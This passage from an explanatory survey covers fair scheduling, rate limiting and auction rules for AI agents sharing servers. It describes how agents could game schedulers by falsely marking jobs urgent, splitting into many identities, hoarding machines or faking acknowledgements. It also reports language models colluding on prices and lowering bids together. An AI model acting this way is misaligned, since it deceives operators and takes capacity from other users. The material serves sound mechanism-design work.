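| Each sender's packets at the switch | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Each sender's satisfaction, r − c/4 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

At equilibrium under first-come, first-served scheduling, a sender that raises its rate slightly bears only about 38 percent of the extra queueing it causes. Under Fair Share, the sender bears all of the extra queueing it causes, so senders settle at the rate that is best for the group.

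Shenker proved that Fair Share always has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that senders reach it by simple trial and error. At that equilibrium, no sender would prefer another's combination of rate and queue. Even away from equilibrium, no sender's queue is longer than it would be if everyone sent at that sender's rate. First come, first served guarantees none of these properties. But no method in the broad class that Shenker studied can guarantee an efficient outcome when senders want different things. The proofs cover one switch with random arrivals, and Fair Share is similar to fair queueing but not mathematically equivalent to it.

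### Token buckets

Many services use a simpler tool, the token bucket, to enforce rate limits. The bucket gains permits, called tokens, at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of B. Each request uses one token, and the service delays or refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A user can therefore get at most B + rt requests through in any period of t seconds.

A token bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one a second lets an agent that has been idle send 20 requests at once, but no more than 80 in any minute. A limit of 60 requests per clock minute is easier to exploit, because an agent could send 60 just before the minute ends and 60 more just after. Retrying early doesn't help an agent under a token bucket, because retries don't refill it.

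A fixed limit ignores how busy the service is. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute and has 100 customers. Limiting each customer to ten requests a minute protects everyone, but when only five customers are active, 95 percent of the server's capacity goes unused. A limit of 200 would let those five use the whole server, but all 100 customers together could then send 20,000 requests a minute.

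*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2024) measured this trade-off using ten minutes of traffic based on records from a public chatbot service, with 27 clients sharing one model server. The last row is the scheduler the paper introduced. A smaller gap means clients received more equal service.

| Method | Tokens processed per second | Average gap in service between clients |
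|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 434 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 340 | 84 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 694 | 196 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 747 | 309 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 779 | 252 |

The strictest limit gave the most equal service but wasted more than half of the server's capacity. The Virtual Token Counter wasted almost none, but its service was less equal than under the two stricter limits.

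### Counting a language model's work

In the table, "tokens" means the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, not permits. Counting requests instead of tokens is unfair for the same reason that counting packets is unfair. If one client sends requests of 2,000 tokens and another sends requests of 200, serving them in turn gives the first client about ten times as much of the model's work.

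Fair queueing can't simply take over, because it needs to know a packet's length in advance and nobody knows how long a model's answer will be. Output also costs more than input, since the model can read many input tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. Sheng and colleagues therefore charge clients as the work happens, typically 1 unit per input token and 2 per output token. The server processes a batch of requests together, and the algorithm works as follows:

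1. Every client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a request, the server raises its counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher already. If nobody is waiting, the server uses the counter of the client that last left the queue.
3. When the batch has room, the server takes the oldest request of the client with the lowest counter and charges that client for the input tokens. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit in memory.
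4. Each time the model writes another token for every request in the batch, the server charges each client 2 units per token.
5. Finished requests leave the batch, which makes room for others.

Suppose one client's requests each have 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, and another's have 100 of each. The scheduler counts each long request as 3,000 units and each short one as 300. If the server handled one request at a time, it would serve about ten short requests for every long one.

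Step 2 stops clients from saving up credit. Without it, a client that had been idle while another's counter rose to a million could take over the server until its own counter caught up. When Sheng and colleagues tested a version without this step, a client that had sent little in the first five minutes got far more than its share in the next five.

For two clients that both always have requests waiting, the difference in service never exceeds

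2 × max(wᵢL, wₒM),

where wᵢ and wₒ are the charges per input and output token, L is the longest possible input and M is the number of tokens that fit in a batch. With room for 10,000 tokens, as in most of the tests, the limit is 40,000 units, whether the clients compete for a minute or a day. No scheduler that always fills the available memory and never interrupts a request can guarantee less than half of that.

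In one test, a client sent a steady 30 requests a minute while a greedy client kept increasing its rate until it exceeded its share. The steady client's response time hardly changed. The greedy client's extra requests waited, and it still got as much service as any other client with a full queue. The scheduler doesn't try to tell greedy clients from heavy users, so it has no false positives.

### Agents that make chains of calls

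An AI agent usually makes many calls to a model before it finishes a task, and each may depend on the last. If every call waits ten seconds, a person with one question waits ten seconds, but an agent that makes 50 calls in a row waits more than eight minutes. A scheduler that treats all requests or tokens equally can therefore delay some tasks much more than others.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of resource use. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single count can measure fairness universally, and keeps separate counters for users' experience and the resources they consume. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures memory instead, because memory often limits how many requests a server can run at once. While the model writes an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far. A request with p input and d output tokens therefore counts as about pd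 + d²/2 units, where one unit is one token stored for one step.

| Request | Charge by Sheng and colleagues | Charge by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens in, 100 out | 1,200 | 105,000 |
| 100 tokens in, 1,000 out | 2,100 | 600,000 |

The long answer costs 1.75 times as much as the long question by one measure and 5.7 times as much by the other.

Yang and colleagues also schedule whole agents instead of single calls. If two agents each need the full server for 100 seconds and share it equally, both finish after 200 seconds. If the server runs them one after the other, the first finishes after 100 seconds and the second still finishes after 200. Their scheduler serves agents in the order they would finish under ideal equal sharing. In tests with 300 agents, the average completion time was 57.5 percent lower than with the Virtual Token Counter, and 92 percent of agents finished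 at least as early.

This method has to predict each agent's total resource use when it arrives. The predictions were off by 53 percent on average, but random errors did little harm. Scaling the true values up or down by random factors of up to three raised the average completion time by only 9.5 percent. Deliberate errors could be more harmful. An agent that needs 100 units of resources would normally finish after a rival that needs 50, but if its principal submitted the work as ten separate agents that need 10 units each, all ten would go before the rival.

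*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Duru, a system that tracks how far each agent has fallen behind instead of predicting its remaining work, which failures and retries make hard to estimate. An agent's score is the processor time it was entitled to under equal sharing, divided by the time its completed work would have taken on an otherwise idle server. For example, an agent that was entitled to 60 seconds but completed only 20 seconds' worth of work scores 3. Duru serves the agents with the highest scores first.

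An agent doesn't get a larger entitlement by starting sub-agents. Suppose a lone agent shares two processors with a group of four, made up of an agent and the three sub-agents it started. If all five had equal shares, the group would get 1.6 processors and the lone agent 0.4. Duru's calculation entitles the lone agent and the group to one processor each, and each member of the group to a quarter of a processor. A principal could still gain by starting four agents separately, because Duru treats each as the root of its own group.

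Agents that pause to run a test or search the web also complicate sharing. The server can keep a paused agent's stored results in memory, which avoids recomputing them but may keep other agents out. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with 100 agents, keeping these results lowered the median slowdown, relative to an equal share, from 1.4 to 1.0, but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. Duru therefore lets in an agent that has waited too long, even if this exceeds the memory budget.

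Compared with a leading scheduler, Duru lowered the 99th percentile by 14 to 80 percent in 14 of 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. It raised the 99th percentile in the other combination because long inputs slowed other agents' calls that had already started. Duru's total throughput was 92 to 127 percent of the other scheduler's. The tests replayed records of coding agents' work, so they show how Duru handles competing agents but not agents that try to exploit it.

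### Feedback that a receiver can fake

A scheduler can be exploited if it relies on information from the agents it is supposed to control. TCP had this weakness because a sender sets its rate according to acknowledgements from the receiver. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a greedy web browser could use false acknowledgements to make an honest server send arbitrarily fast, and still receive all the data intact.

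A receiver can exploit TCP's slow start, in which each acknowledgement lets the sender have one more packet in transit. If the receiver acknowledges each packet in ten pieces, the number of packets in transit grows from 1 to 11 to 121, instead of from 1 to 2 to 4. The sender can prevent this by counting the amount of data acknowledged instead of the number of acknowledgements.

A receiver can also acknowledge data that hasn't arrived, which hides losses from the sender and makes the connection seem faster than it is. To prevent this, Savage and colleagues proposed that the sender put a nonce, a random number used once, in each packet. To acknowledge a series of packets, the receiver has to return the sum of their nonces. If three packets carry 5, 9 and 4, the correct answer is 18, and a receiver that never got the second packet would have to guess the sum.

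Savage and colleagues also considered why not everyone was already cheating. One explanation was that web servers could cheat but had little to gain, while browsers would benefit but seemed unable to cheat because they only receive data. False acknowledgements give browsers a way to do it.

Later engineers applied the idea to networks that mark packets during congestion instead of dropping them. The receiver is supposed to report each mark, and it can't easily hide one because the mark erases the packet's nonce. Each nonce was a single bit, so a cheater could guess it correctly half the time but would get away with hiding ten marks only about once in 1,000 tries. *Re-ECN and the ECN Nonce* points out that a TCP sender can't tell a receiver that refuses to cooperate from one that doesn't support the marking system. It suggests that during congestion, senders could favour receivers that do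 support it.

A protocol should not rely on reports it cannot check. The Virtual Token Counter follows this rule because the server itself counts the tokens it processes. A queue that lets agents label their own requests as urgent breaks it. A scheduler like Duru also breaks it if it relies on agents to report which of them belong together, because an agent could present its sub-agents as unrelated.

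An operator can often measure what an agent would otherwise report. For example, it can check whether an agent waited after a refusal by recording when it sent the refusal and when the next request came. Where it can't measure something, it can ask for evidence that is hard to fake. If an agent claims to be busy in order to keep its place on a machine, the operator could require it to submit partial results. Some claims, such as how much a principal needs a resource, have no such evidence, so the operator needs rules under which a false claim brings no gain.

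### Where a scheduler cannot help

A fair scheduler divides capacity among identities, so its fairness depends on how well the operator knows who is behind each request. Nagle recognised in 1985 that a malicious computer could use many false source addresses to get a larger share, but he treated this as a security problem and set it aside. It is a central problem for AI agents, because extra accounts are often easy to open and many websites have no accounts.

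The scheduler also has to be at the bottleneck. If a model interface divides its capacity fairly but the agents all send their code to one overloaded test server, they will compete there instead. Nagle warned that fair switches don't make a whole network fair and recommended his method mainly for bottlenecks, such as the entrance to a large network.

Refusing requests takes capacity too. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and refusing one takes 1 percent as much work as handling it. An agent that sends 5,000 excess requests a second uses up half of the server on refusals, and one that sends 10,000 uses up all of it, even if every request is refused. Dropping connections early reduces the work of refusing, but a large enough flood can still fill the link to the server before requests reach the scheduler.

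Many shared resources have no single owner who could install a scheduler, so other users still depend on agents to yield. On a Wi-Fi channel, an access point can choose the order of its own transmissions but can't stop a nearby device from transmitting out of turn. The web has no single owner either, so each small site has to protect itself from crawlers that visit thousands of sites, and the site's owner often can't easily change the software and hardware it runs on.

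## Rules for agents that misstate their needs

An operator often can't check how much work an agent has left or how urgent that work is. But it can choose a strategy-proof allocation rule, under which no agent gains by misstating its needs, whatever the others report.

Giving urgent jobs priority is a common rule, but it gives agents a reason to exaggerate their urgency. Suppose a machine runs one job at a time, each job takes ten minutes, and ten agents have submitted one job each. Two of the jobs are urgent and go first, so they finish after 15 minutes on average, and the other eight finish after 65. If one of those eight agents falsely marks its job as urgent, and the machine runs urgent jobs in random order, that job finishes after 20 minutes on average. The other seven agents have a similar incentive. If all ten jobs are marked urgent, each finishes after 55 minutes on average, so the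 two genuinely urgent jobs take nearly four times as long as before.

People game schedulers in similar ways. The talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples. One cloud provider set separate quotas for two kinds of task, and users who found the first quota too low ran tasks of the first kind in slots meant for the second. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80 percent of the time, so users ran loops that did no useful work.

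### Several resources at once

For a single resource, max-min sharing is strategy-proof, because an agent that overstates its needs can gain only capacity it has no use for. But most computing jobs need both processors and memory, and some need much more of one than the other. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011) extends max-min sharing to such cases. An agent's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and its dominant share is that fraction. The rule makes the smallest dominant share as large as possible.

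In the standard example, agents A and B share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 11 percent of the processors and 22 percent of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 33 percent of the processors and 6 percent of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

The scheduler starts the next task for the agent with the smaller dominant share. If it begins with A, the order is A, B, A, B, A. A's three tasks then use 12 GB, and B's two tasks use 6 processors. Both agents have a dominant share of two thirds, and no processors are left.

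B can't run more tasks by lying about its needs. The table treats tasks as divisible and counts only those B can actually run with what it receives.

| What B reports for each task | A's tasks | B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 processors and 1 GB (the truth) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 processors and 1 GB | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 processors and 2 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 3 processors and 6 GB | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 processors and 1 GB | 3 | 2 |

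The general argument has two cases. The rule raises every agent's dominant share together until some resource runs out. Let s be the level the shares reach if B is honest and s′ the level they reach if B lies.

- If s′ is no higher than s, B holds at most a fraction s′ of any resource, including the one it really needs most. It can't run more tasks than before.
- If s′ is higher than s, every other agent gets more of every resource it uses. That leaves B less of the resource that ran out when B was honest, so B runs fewer tasks.

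The proof assumes that each agent needs resources in fixed proportions, needs some of every resource, and always has more tasks to run. It also assumes that each agent has only one identity. If B posed as two agents and reported its true needs for each, it could run 2.4 tasks instead of 2, and A would drop from 3 tasks to 1.8.

Economists might instead give each agent an equal part of every resource and let the agents trade in a perfectly competitive market. In the example, A would run about 4.1 tasks and B 1.6, so the machines would do more work in total. But as Ghodsi and colleagues show, this market isn't strategy-proof. B could raise its share of the processors from 55 to 60 percent, enough for 1.8 tasks, by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

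Another rule adds up each agent's shares of all the resources and makes the totals equal. It is strategy-proof but can leave an agent worse off than it would be with its own half of the cluster. Suppose two agents share 70 processors and 70 GB, and one agent's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB while the other's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. The first agent gets only 43 percent of each resource. Dominant Resource Fairness guarantees each of n agents at least 1/n of some resource.

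An operator can also measure what tasks use instead of asking agents what they need. Strategy-proofness is still useful then, because otherwise an agent could inflate its measured use, as the search company's users did.

### Demand that changes over time

The rules so far treat demand as fixed, but *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) reports that it varied widely in records from Google and Snowflake, a cloud database company. Some users' demand changed by a factor of 17 within minutes.

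If the operator divides capacity only once, agents have a reason to claim more than they need at the start. In one of the paper's examples, a user gets three units of useful capacity over five rounds by honestly asking for one unit, but five by asking for two. Dividing capacity again each round prevents this but ignores what users received before. Under this rule, one user in the same example gets 10 units and another gets 5, although both wanted the same total.

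Agents may also hoard idle machines, because an agent that releases one gets nothing in return and may have to queue for another later. Karma gives agents credits for releasing capacity, and these credits improve their chances of getting it when it is short.

In the simplest version, every agent receives credits equal to its fair share each round and spends one credit per unit it uses. If demand exceeds supply, each unit goes to the agent with the most credits at that moment. Suppose agents A, B and C share six machines, so the fair share is two, and each starts with 10 credits.

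| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: wants | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Round 1: gets | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Credits after round 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Round 2: wants and gets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credits after round 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Round 3: wants | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Round 3: gets | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Credits after round 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total received | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each of the three agents wants eight machines in total and gets six. Max-min sharing in each round would have given each agent two machines in round 3, for totals of 8, 6 and 4.

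If C hoards two machines it doesn't need in round 1, each agent gets two machines in that round and keeps 10 credits. C then has no advantage in round 3 and gets two machines instead of four, so its useful total falls from six to four.

A gets nothing in round 3, which could be a serious problem if it is in the middle of a task. Karma therefore lets the operator guarantee each agent part of its fair share in every round. An agent that needs less than its guarantee earns a credit for each unit another agent borrows from it. If the operator guaranteed half the fair share, A would get one machine in round 3.

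Vuppalapati and colleagues tested this version with the memory demands of 100 Snowflake users over 900 one-second rounds. The best-served user got 4 times as much memory as the worst-served under max-min sharing, but only 1.5 times as much under Karma. Users used about 95 percent of the memory under both rules. In another test, some users always claimed at least their fair share. Honest reporting would have met 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand.

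Karma isn't fully strategy-proof. An agent can never increase its total useful allocation by overstating demand, but it can increase it by up to half by understating demand. To be sure of gaining, the agent has to know everyone's future demand, and with 100 users a wrong guess could cut its total by a factor of up to 51. Agents that collude to understate demand could increase their total useful allocation by up to a factor of two. These results have been proved only for the version of Karma without guaranteed shares. According to *Credit Fairness* (2026), nobody has formally analysed the version with them.

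Karma also handles only one resource. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) analyses several resources under changing demand, using a rule that takes past allocations into account. Users can gain by lying under that rule, but the paper proves a limit on the gain, and the limit depends on how differently users value the resources.

Karma assumes that unmet demand disappears at the end of each round, but an agent whose job doesn't run usually still needs to run it later. Karma also gives new users the average number of credits, so an agent that has spent most of its credits could gain by opening a new account. It therefore suits teams within one company better than anonymous visitors to a website.

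### Paying for priority

Prices can discourage false claims of urgency by making them costly. In a second-price auction, each agent submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents compete for one machine slot that is worth $8 to A, $5 to B and $3 to C. If all bid honestly, A wins, pays $5 and gains $3.

A can't do better by changing its $8 bid, because any bid above $5 wins the slot at the same price and any bid below $5 loses it. If B bids $9 to look more urgent, it wins but pays $8 for a slot worth only $5 to it. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so honest bidding is always at least as good as any alternative.

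Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference Auctions* that most large model providers sell priority through two or three fixed-price tiers. They propose letting customers bid for earlier places in the queue instead. In each bid, the customer states how much it is worth to move a request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving halfway is worth half as much. Each customer pays for the harm its bids do to the others, a method economists call Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments.

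If the same three agents each have one request in the queue, the order is A, B, C. Without A's bid, B and C would each be one place further forward, which is half the queue. That move would be worth $2.50 to B and $1.50 to C, so A pays the total, $4. B pays $1.50 because it delays only C, and C pays nothing because it delays nobody.

Serving requests strictly in order of bid can slow the whole server. A model server can reuse its work when consecutive requests begin with the same text, but sorting by bid can separate those requests. In the tests, sorting by bid alone made average delays up to 12 times as long. Harris and colleagues keep similar requests together and serve the group with the highest average bid first. When bids were independent of one another, this raised the total value to customers by up to 18.6 percent over an order that ignored bids, with almost no loss of speed. The tests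 used synthetic bids and assumed they were honest, so the results show what the auction could achieve but not how agents would behave in it.

With congestion pricing, an operator can raise its price when demand is high instead of collecting bids. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and receives 150, of which 40 are worth 10 cents each to their senders, 60 are worth 4 cents and 50 are worth 1 cent. At a price of 2 cents per request, the senders of the last 50 have no reason to pay, and the service can handle the other 100. When the service isn't busy, the price can fall to zero.

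Simple proportional pricing gives the highest total benefit after costs if each user takes the price as given, a known result cited in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005). However, a large user may realize that its own demand raises the price and buy less than it otherwise would.

Under proportional bidding, each user's share of the capacity matches its share of the payments. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved that even when users bid strategically, their total benefit from a single resource is at least three quarters of the highest possible.

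A simple case can come arbitrarily close to that limit. Suppose one large user values the whole link at $1, and a great many small users value it at just over 50 cents. Giving the large user the whole link would produce a benefit of $1. In equilibrium, the large user bids 25 cents and the small users together bid another 25, so each side gets half the link and the total benefit is about 50 + 25 = 75 cents. If the large user doubled its bid, it would get two thirds of the link, but its benefit minus its bid would fall from 25 to about 17 cents.

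The result limits the lost benefit but does not make the rule strategy-proof, because the large user gains by bidding as if it wanted less. The result also assumes that users act separately.

### Rich principals and bidding rings

Prices favour principals with more money. A student whose thesis is due in an hour may be able to pay only $2 for a place in the queue, while a trading firm may pay $20 to run a routine report. An auction serves the firm first, although the student's need is probably more urgent. *To Spend or to Gain* (2025) notes that people often consider money an unfair way to ration public resources.

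One reply is to give everyone an equal budget of credits that they can't buy or sell. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) studies a form in which the user who gets the resource gives credits to those who yield. (This is a bidding scheme, different from the Karma scheduler.) Suppose the student and the firm each have 10 credits. If the student bids 4 for an urgent job and the firm bids 1 for a routine one, the student gets the slot and gives the firm 4 credits. The student now has 6 and the firm has 14, so the firm can outbid the student when it has something urgent. A principal that marks everything as urgent soon runs out of credits.

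The researchers tested the idea on people recruited online, who met in random pairs and bid according to how urgently they needed a resource. Almost everyone did at least as well as under random allocation. The subjects often departed from the best strategy, but the scheme still improved results when their bids were off by three or four credits on average.

Credits restrain only agents that expect to need the resource again, so an agent on its last task can spend all its credits. Equal budgets also raise again the question of whom to be fair to, since a person with ten accounts gets ten budgets. The operator can give larger principals larger budgets, but must then check their size.

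Bidders can also collude. In the auction for one slot, A and B could agree that B will bid nothing. A then pays C's bid of $3 instead of B's $5, and the two can split the $2 saving. The slot still goes to the agent that values it most, so only the operator loses. A minimum price of $4 would cut the saving to $1. In the Karma scheduler, by contrast, a colluding group can gain by taking capacity from other users.

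AI agents may collude without an explicit agreement. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models setting prices for competing sellers arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In Yao and colleagues' network-bidding game, agents lowered their bids together after being told of the saving in the prompt. In their other game, where each agent chose a quantity, cooperation ended abruptly once the agents valued the resource very differently. Harris and colleagues leave designing a collusion-resistant auction to future work.

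Auctions also need enough bidders. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tests a market in which agents buy and sell unfinished tasks, such as a text to be translated through several languages. When only one agent could do each step, the market failed completely because earlier agents couldn't recover their costs. Adding competitors for each step solved this. The paper recommends an auction in which winners pay their own bids, since the second-price version could require unlimited subsidies from the platform.

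### How language models bid

A strategy-proof auction only helps if agents recognize that honesty is their best strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this in a second-price auction with three bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. They deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes.

All four models bid too little on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too much. Some bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. The researchers then used an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises in steps and each agent only decides whether to stay or leave. The last agent remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out, so the outcome should be the same as in the sealed auction.

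| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock helps because an agent doesn't have to reason about what others might bid. It can stay until the price reaches its value. Setting out the possible outcomes in the prompt also roughly halved the errors, but prompts that asked agents to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so operators may not need such help for current agents.

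Markets with both buyers and sellers seem harder for language models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that prices in these models' markets don't reliably settle at the competitive level and don't get as close to it as prices in human markets do.

Other experiments give agents a computing budget. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents working on a joint task bid for the right to send messages. With training, they learned to stay silent more often on a budget of 100,000 tokens of text than on a budget of a million. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) charges eight models credits for hints and tests in a programming contest, so they must choose which help is worth the credits. Both experiments examine whether agents spend carefully, not whether they report their needs honestly.

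None of these experiments had agents with different principals bid for time on a shared machine. The network game of Yao and colleagues comes closest, but they gave the agents the exact value of the capacity in the prompt. A real agent would have to estimate the value of finishing sooner, and could get it wrong without meaning to deceive.

A principal could instead set a budget and leave the bidding to a simple program. Harris and colleagues designed one that multiplies all of a customer's stated values by the same factor, lowering the factor when spending runs too fast and raising it when too slow. In their simulations, total value to customers was about 10 percent lower on average than in a single auction without budgets. The factor differed between customers, so the bids no longer showed accurately whose request was worth more.
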